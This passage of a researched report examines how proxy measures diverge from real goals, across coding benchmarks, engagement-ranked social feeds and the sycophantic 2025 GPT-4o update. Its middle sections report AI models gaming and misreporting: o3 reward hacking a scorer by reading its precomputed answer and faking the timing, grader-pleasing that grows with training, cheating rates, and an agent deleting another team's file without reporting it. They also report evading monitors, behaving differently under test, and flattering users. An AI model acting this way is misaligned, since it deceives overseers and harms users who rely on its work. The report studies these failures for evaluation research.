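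A gap that widened as models improved would be stronger evidence of divergence than a constant one. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but it considers this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were state of the art when released, the difference shrank to about 4 points a year, with a margin of error several times as large.

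### Correct patches that fail and fixes that models remember

Between roughly August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description.

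In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. For example, one set of tests checks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. In one of these tasks, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one.

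The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of tasks contained errors.

METR's study seems to contradict this. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch wrongly rejected on only one task. But OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. METR's small sample came from a pilot and a later check, and many of those patches may have failed because they were wrong. The two studies also measured different things, since a test could reject some good patches without having rejected any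 in METR's sample. Overly strict tests are probably uncommon across the benchmark but common among the tasks that separate the best models, so they matter more as scores rise.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the Django version that introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for the username bug when given only the task's ID.

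These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they do not show how many points this added to their scores. Epoch AI blocks internet access during its runs and deletes the project's later history so that a model cannot look up the human fix, but these steps do not remove what the model has already memorised.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's later audit of this benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review, and AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task,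 judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Many of the faults were familiar, such as strict tests and missing requirements. The engineers also named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The pass rate suggests that models passed some broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix, although OpenAI found that contamination was rarer and milder here than in SWE-bench Verified.

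However, broken tasks cannot account for the whole 57-point rise in the pass rate. If models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would add at most 34 points, so at least 23 points came from tasks that the reviewers did not consider broken. Models probably became much better at this kind of work, even though the final score is a poor measure of their ability.

### FrontierCode and the judgement of maintainers

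OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch, which is closer to the question METR had asked.

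For each task, a maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some of them as essential. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check what the code does. If a valid patch uses different names from the original, a language model can adapt the tests to fit it, which makes them less likely to reject valid work. Any new tests written by the model under evaluation must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. Further checks limit how much code the patch touches, and a language model assesses its style. Before using a task, its author tries to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution and checks that a valid but unusual solution passes.

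One task requires a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same message, so the patch would pass a test that compares the output. FrontierCode rejects it because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and more criteria for thoroughness. For instance, a bug report might mention one faulty piece of code when the same fault exists in another. These are some of the scores on the two versions.

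| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

All the scores fell on the harder tasks, some much further than others. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and 28 points behind on version 2.0. Models that look similar when a task is well specified can evidently differ a lot when they have to work out what the user left unsaid.

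FrontierCode's grader can still be wrong. The language model that assesses style may make mistakes, and a criterion may reflect one person's taste, because maintainers' judgement varies. METR found that its reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that projects had already adopted. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project accepted, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the accepted code. One accepted change contained a security hole. A maintainer's approval is therefore also a proxy for good code, and neither approval nor a list of criteria can fully predict how easy the code will be to maintain years later.

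Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot easily check them for these errors in the way that OpenAI audited the public benchmarks. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer false passes and in another as fewer marking errors of any kind. Some models can use the internet during the test. A run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, but a run that does so undetected keeps its score.

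Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) uses FrontierCode to promote SWE-2, a model the company built by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2's score then fell by more than half on version 2.0, but its lead over Kimi K3 was 6.2 points, compared with 5.8 points on version 1.1. The extra training therefore seems to have helped on the new tasks too, although the fall alone might suggest that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the earlier version.

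### Models that interfere with the scoring

Faulty tests can mislead even when a model genuinely attempts the task, but a model can also get a high score by interfering with the marking, which is a form of reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system timed the program and compared its answer with a known correct answer. o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already computed, without doing the calculation itself. It also altered the timing so that the system could not measure how long the program really took. As a result, the program appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

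The rate of reward hacking varied widely between tests. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where it occurred in roughly 30% of runs overall and in every run of one task. METR suggests that reward hacking was easier on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, but the tasks were also harder and the set-up was different. METR regularly looks for successful cheating and removes it from the scores it publishes.

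METR probably missed some cases. It looked for suspiciously high scores and had another model read through the runs, and people then checked whatever either method flagged. In a comparison on an older model's runs, the two methods together found five real cases but overlapped on only two.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of this behaviour. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it maintained that its actions were what the user wanted. Telling it how to behave made little difference. METR gave o3 one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response contained a plan to reward hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a rate of 80% with the original prompt and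 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. That is a difference of 16 runs against 19, which could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs.

People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

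### Training that strengthens siding with the grader

METR suspected that o3 had learned this behaviour during reinforcement learning. This is difficult to test by watching a model work, because a model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to score well with the grader will act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

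The researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its grader's preferences, both copies should break the promise about equally often.

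A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. In a second set of experiments, the documents described harmless preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader when it disagreed with users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, so the late versions had not simply become more inclined to believe whatever they read.

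The trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The o3 results also come from a single training run without the safety training that developers normally add before release, so they don't estimate how the released o3 behaves. Højmark and colleagues found a related pattern in another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. Changing what the original model believed about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 points towards what the grader would reward. The average shift was 86 points for a copy that had been trained to reward hack. A habit of pleasing the grader could be hard to remove by adding more tests, because a model that correctly predicts what each test rewards will pass those too.

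### How often current models cheat

The security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes figures for how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

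OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

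Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 and had one of the lowest cheating rates, which shows that a model can be capable without cheating often. These rates are not comparable with METR's figures for o3, because the tasks and the definition of cheating are different. They also do not measure how much cheating inflates scores on any coding benchmark.

A low rate of cheating could still be due partly to the test missing some of it. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and fixing them. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user.

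## Engagement: what social media feeds choose to show

When someone opens Facebook or TikTok, the company has far more posts than she will ever read. It can't check its choice of posts against a right answer, as it could with a question about a birthday or a bug, and it can't observe how much she would gain from each post. Large platforms therefore tend to rank posts by how much engagement they expect each one to get.

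### How a feed ranks posts

The ranking program first collects posts it could show, from accounts the user follows and often from others. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability that this user will take each of several actions. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, which the company sets according to how much it wants that action to count, and adds up the results:

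score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The program then sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first. In April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten actions, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

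Suppose the program has to rank two posts, a neighbour's guide to fixing a dripping tap and a quarrel about parking. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5. The last two columns give each post's score when a comment has a weight of 1 and when it has a weight of 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 5 |
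|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | 20% | 2% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Parking quarrel | 5% | 12% | 3% | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The guide ranks first when a comment's weight is below 2.5, and the quarrel ranks first when it is above that, although the posts and the readers are the same in both cases. Even perfectly accurate predictions would not put the guide back on top, because a comment thanking the neighbour adds as much to the score as one insulting him.

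Companies also adjust a post's total score. Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50 to 90%, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. But the score had no upper limit, so the penalty did little to the most popular posts. A harmful post with 1,000 points would still have 100 after the largest cut, enough to rank above a harmless post with 60.

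### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Internal documents described in CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* show that the company responded that December with a plan to rank its News Feed by a new metric. The metric, "meaningful social interactions", gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations. Facebook introduced the term publicly in January 2018. According to Gizmodo, which released many of the documents, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the metric would help to prioritise personal connections.

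Facebook may well have wanted both closer friendships and more activity, but these aims require different weights when a post attracts many responses because it annoys people.

The best-known weight was the one Facebook gave to the emoji reactions it had added alongside the like button ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"). *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), reported that each reaction counted five times as much as a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it signals a stronger emotional impression. However, the formula did not account for what the person meant. Someone who clicked the angry face to object to a violent image could push that image into more people's feeds. Zuckerberg acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike.

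*Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, Machine Learning Times' extract from the Post's article, quotes an employee who warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. An outside report the same year, which Nieman Lab summarises, found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. That report is weaker evidence because the news also changes from year to year.

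Defending Facebook, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had tested several versions before launch, had done significant research and aimed to improve people's experience, according to Canal Meio, a Brazilian news outlet. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that this research included a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Facebook used the answers to check and adjust its weights. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. This supports giving extra weight to a comment from a close friend, but it is weaker support for valuing one kind of click five times as much as another.

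After several smaller adjustments and more internal research, Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022) reports that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the Post's findings. Both results make sense, since angry was the least common reaction and was much more frequent on posts with misinformation. The extra weight had apparently made the content worse without increasing engagement. This is a criticism of one weight, but it also shows that a company can sometimes repair a proxy with little loss to itself.

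### The Twitter audit

The Facebook documents contain little evidence about whether users wanted the posts that the formula chose. Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about their own feeds in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalised feed and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants which emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked about hostility and about feelings towards each political side.

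Comparing the two sets separates the effect of ranking from the effect of whom users choose to follow, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed. The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied for the chronological feed.

| What participants reported | Personalised feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
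| Author expressed hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Ranking by engagement clearly selected angrier and more hostile tweets. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, though also slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company that tests whether its feed brings people back would end up promoting pleasant posts.

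The last two rows matter most for judging the proxy. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised feed. Participants also preferred its tweets overall, but by a tiny margin, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, showing the newest ones would have suited users better.

The researchers then simulated a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and hostility than the personalised one, and readers felt happier. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the same people reported both their preferences and their feelings in one survey.

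Ranking by stated preference also had drawbacks. It reduced hostility mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and it showed fewer tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly without people seeing more of their own side. A real platform could choose from a much larger pool of posts, which might include civil ones from opponents that people would welcome. But it would rarely know users' stated preferences, since few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button.

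The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling. They also answered at a single point in time, so the audit doesn't show whether the feelings lasted. The hostility finding is fairly robust to readers misjudging authors' tone, because the researchers got similar results when GPT-4 labelled the tweets.

### Two sets of preferences in one person

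In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer a model of how people could spend more time on a feed that they hardly prefer. Each user has two sets of preferences. System 1 is fast and impulsive, and system 2 is slower and reflects the user's considered wishes. Every post has a separate value for each system. If a post appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next one, whatever system 2 would prefer. Otherwise system 2 decides whether the user stays. They compare this to eating crisps, where a person may take the next one without wanting to and later feel that she ate too many.

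A simplified example shows how this affects the measurement. Suppose a user has 10 posts that she really wants to read. Each is worth 2 points to her considered self, and reading any post costs her 1 point of time. If she stopped after the tenth, she would gain 10 points. But suppose also that half of all posts tempt her to read one more. If *p* is the share of posts that tempt her, she will read

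*p*/(1 − *p*)

extra posts on average, each costing 1 point and worth nothing. With *p* at 50%, that is one extra post, which leaves her with 9 points. The table shows what happens if the company makes posts more tempting, or instead finds more posts that she wants.

| Posts she wants | Share that tempt her to continue | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 90% | 19 | 1 |
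| 10 | 95% | 29 | −9 |
| 18 | 50% | 19 | 17 |

An A/B test would show the same rise in reading in the second and fourth rows, from 11 posts to 19, but one change nearly eliminated the benefit and the other almost doubled it. More data of the same kind would not show which system made each decision.

This can happen even if the company is not cynical. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many complaints about digital products can arise because companies misunderstand their users, even when users' preferences and profits do not conflict. A company that treats every click as a considered choice will sincerely believe that the third row of the table describes the best product.

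Other behaviour, such as when people return to a platform, may be more informative. In the model, system 2 can foresee what system 1 will do, so a user who expected to lose 9 points would not open the app. Milli and colleagues mention a proposal to learn people's considered preferences from when they return. This should help with users who regret last night's scrolling and stay away, but less with those who open the app out of habit. The model also assumes that the considered self is the right judge of welfare, and it shows that heavy use can be a bad sign but not how often it is.

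### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The most prominent evidence against the worst fears about feeds comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and published the results in *Science* in 2023. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

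That is good evidence that switching off engagement ranking for a few months does not make individuals less polarised. It does not show what would happen if every user's feed changed. In the experiment, only some people's feeds changed, so politicians and publishers still had the same reasons to write provocative posts. A change to everyone's feed might alter what they write. The result also neither supports nor undermines engagement as a measure of value, because a feed can fail to give its users anything of value without polarising them.

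Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

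Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other.

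The Meta experiment may have found no effect because it only switched the algorithm off. On X, the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. A study that only switches the algorithm off would miss this lasting effect. But the people who had chosen a chronological feed before the X experiment were an unusual minority and may have been easier to influence. X also differs from Facebook and Instagram in its content and ownership.

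Another independent experiment on X found that a more specific change to the feed can affect polarisation. According to Gauthier and colleagues, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed, and this influenced users' affective polarisation. The amount of hostile material may therefore matter even if replacing the whole ranking system has little effect. A chronological feed stops favouring engaging posts, but it also changes many other things at once.

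Gauthier and colleagues also measured wellbeing, and found no significant effect from switching the algorithm on or off. Engagement rose among the people who switched it on, but this is at most a mild divergence between engagement and measured wellbeing. Life satisfaction depends on far more than one app, so seven weeks of a slightly better or worse feed might not measurably change it. The result is also some evidence against the view that engagement ranking makes the average adult miserable.

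None of these experiments was about children, and the evidence on children is mixed. Scientific American notes that some research finds an addictive effect roughly similar to that of gambling, to which young people are particularly vulnerable, while other studies find that moderate users report higher wellbeing than non-users.

### Legal action on addictive design

Most legal action has concerned young people and the features that prolong use. In Europe, the main law is the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms responsible for risks to their users. In February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke this law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought endless scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode", which is close to system 1 taking over. TikTok called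 the findings "categorically false" and could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could reach billions of euros (NL Times, *“Addictive design”*, 2026).

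In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The case concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies' failure to warn users of the risks. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and its later report on YouTube.

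A second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements, so it did not show whether other juries agreed. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with the two teenage plaintiffs by 30 October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, 2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the companies deny that they designed their products to addict young people.

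The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay nearly all US states a combined total of up to about $17 billion by the states' account, or $18 billion by its own. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

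*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the main terms for users under 18. They include a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. These terms restrict engagement directly, without requiring a better measure of what is good for teenagers. They also put Meta at a competitive disadvantage, because a teenager who reaches the limit can open another app. Meta (2026) says that about $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments.

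The settlement changes the ranking itself only for teenagers who choose a feed without personalised recommendations, or whose parents require one. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that such a feed is the most significant tool for reducing compulsive use and should have been the default. Evidence from X suggests that the default matters. In 2023, when X offered both kinds of feed, 76% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the ranked one, which was the default, though some may have preferred it.

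## Engagement: the ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A feed ranked by predicted engagement can only choose among posts that people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so training it on users' approval can change what it tells them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began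 withdrawing the update on 28 April.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once, for example for being correct, being safe and pleasing users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations.

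Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no measurements for each change, so it is uncertain how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings.

The new version did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their doubts against the good results, and it decided to release the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

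The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel before the release to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some staff had noticed a problem that OpenAI's measurements did not detect.

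On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

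### The weight given to return visits

Return visits, like thumbs ratings, favoured the update. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI released than to the alternatives.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. Return visits have an advantage over time spent, since they don't penalise a chatbot for solving a problem quickly. But the April test suggests flattery can also bring people back.

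Heavy use can accompany harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be partly because lonely or unwell people use it more. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases do not establish how often flattery was the cause, but a person who kept returning to ChatGPT during such a crisis would still raise a count of return visits.

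Pressure to raise usage continued after the update failed. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer when she reads it. If she asks whether to leave her job and open a café, she rates the answer before she has tried the advice. She might rate it differently a year later, but the training data contain only the first rating. An immediate rating is more informative when a user can check the answer right away, for example by running code.

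Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model on predicted human ratings. Their formulas can be applied to a simple case. Suppose a user states something false, and the model either agrees or corrects her, each half the time. Raters compare the two answers and prefer agreement 55% of the time. A standard reward model then gives agreement a higher reward than correction, by

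ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

In the idealised form of training that they study, the model seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The odds of agreement (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting) become

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where β is the optimisation pressure. The table shows how often the trained model agrees with the false statement. The last column shows what happens if raters slightly prefer correction instead.

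| Optimisation pressure (β) | Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Raters prefer agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

At a pressure of 1, the model agrees exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. At 20, it almost always agrees, although raters chose the correction nearly half the time. The same process nearly eliminates sycophancy if raters slightly prefer corrections, so strong optimisation is harmful here only because they slightly prefer agreement. Real training is messier, since a model can give many different answers and the reward model makes mistakes.

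Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

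Thumbs ratings may favour agreement more than other ratings do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person holds any misconception expressed in the question. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who asked, whereas a company can hire other people to judge answers. Nobody has tested the conjecture on ChatGPT's data, but it would help explain why adding a reward based on thumbs ratings could upset a previously stable balance.

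One possible fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would keep agreement at 50% however strongly training optimised the reward. But a program would have to detect agreement, which can be as subtle as leaving out an objection. The detector would be another proxy, and training could exploit its errors.

### Whether ratings are the main cause

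The idea that ratings encourage sycophancy predates 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also analysed 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two answers. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. Optimising for predicted ratings increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

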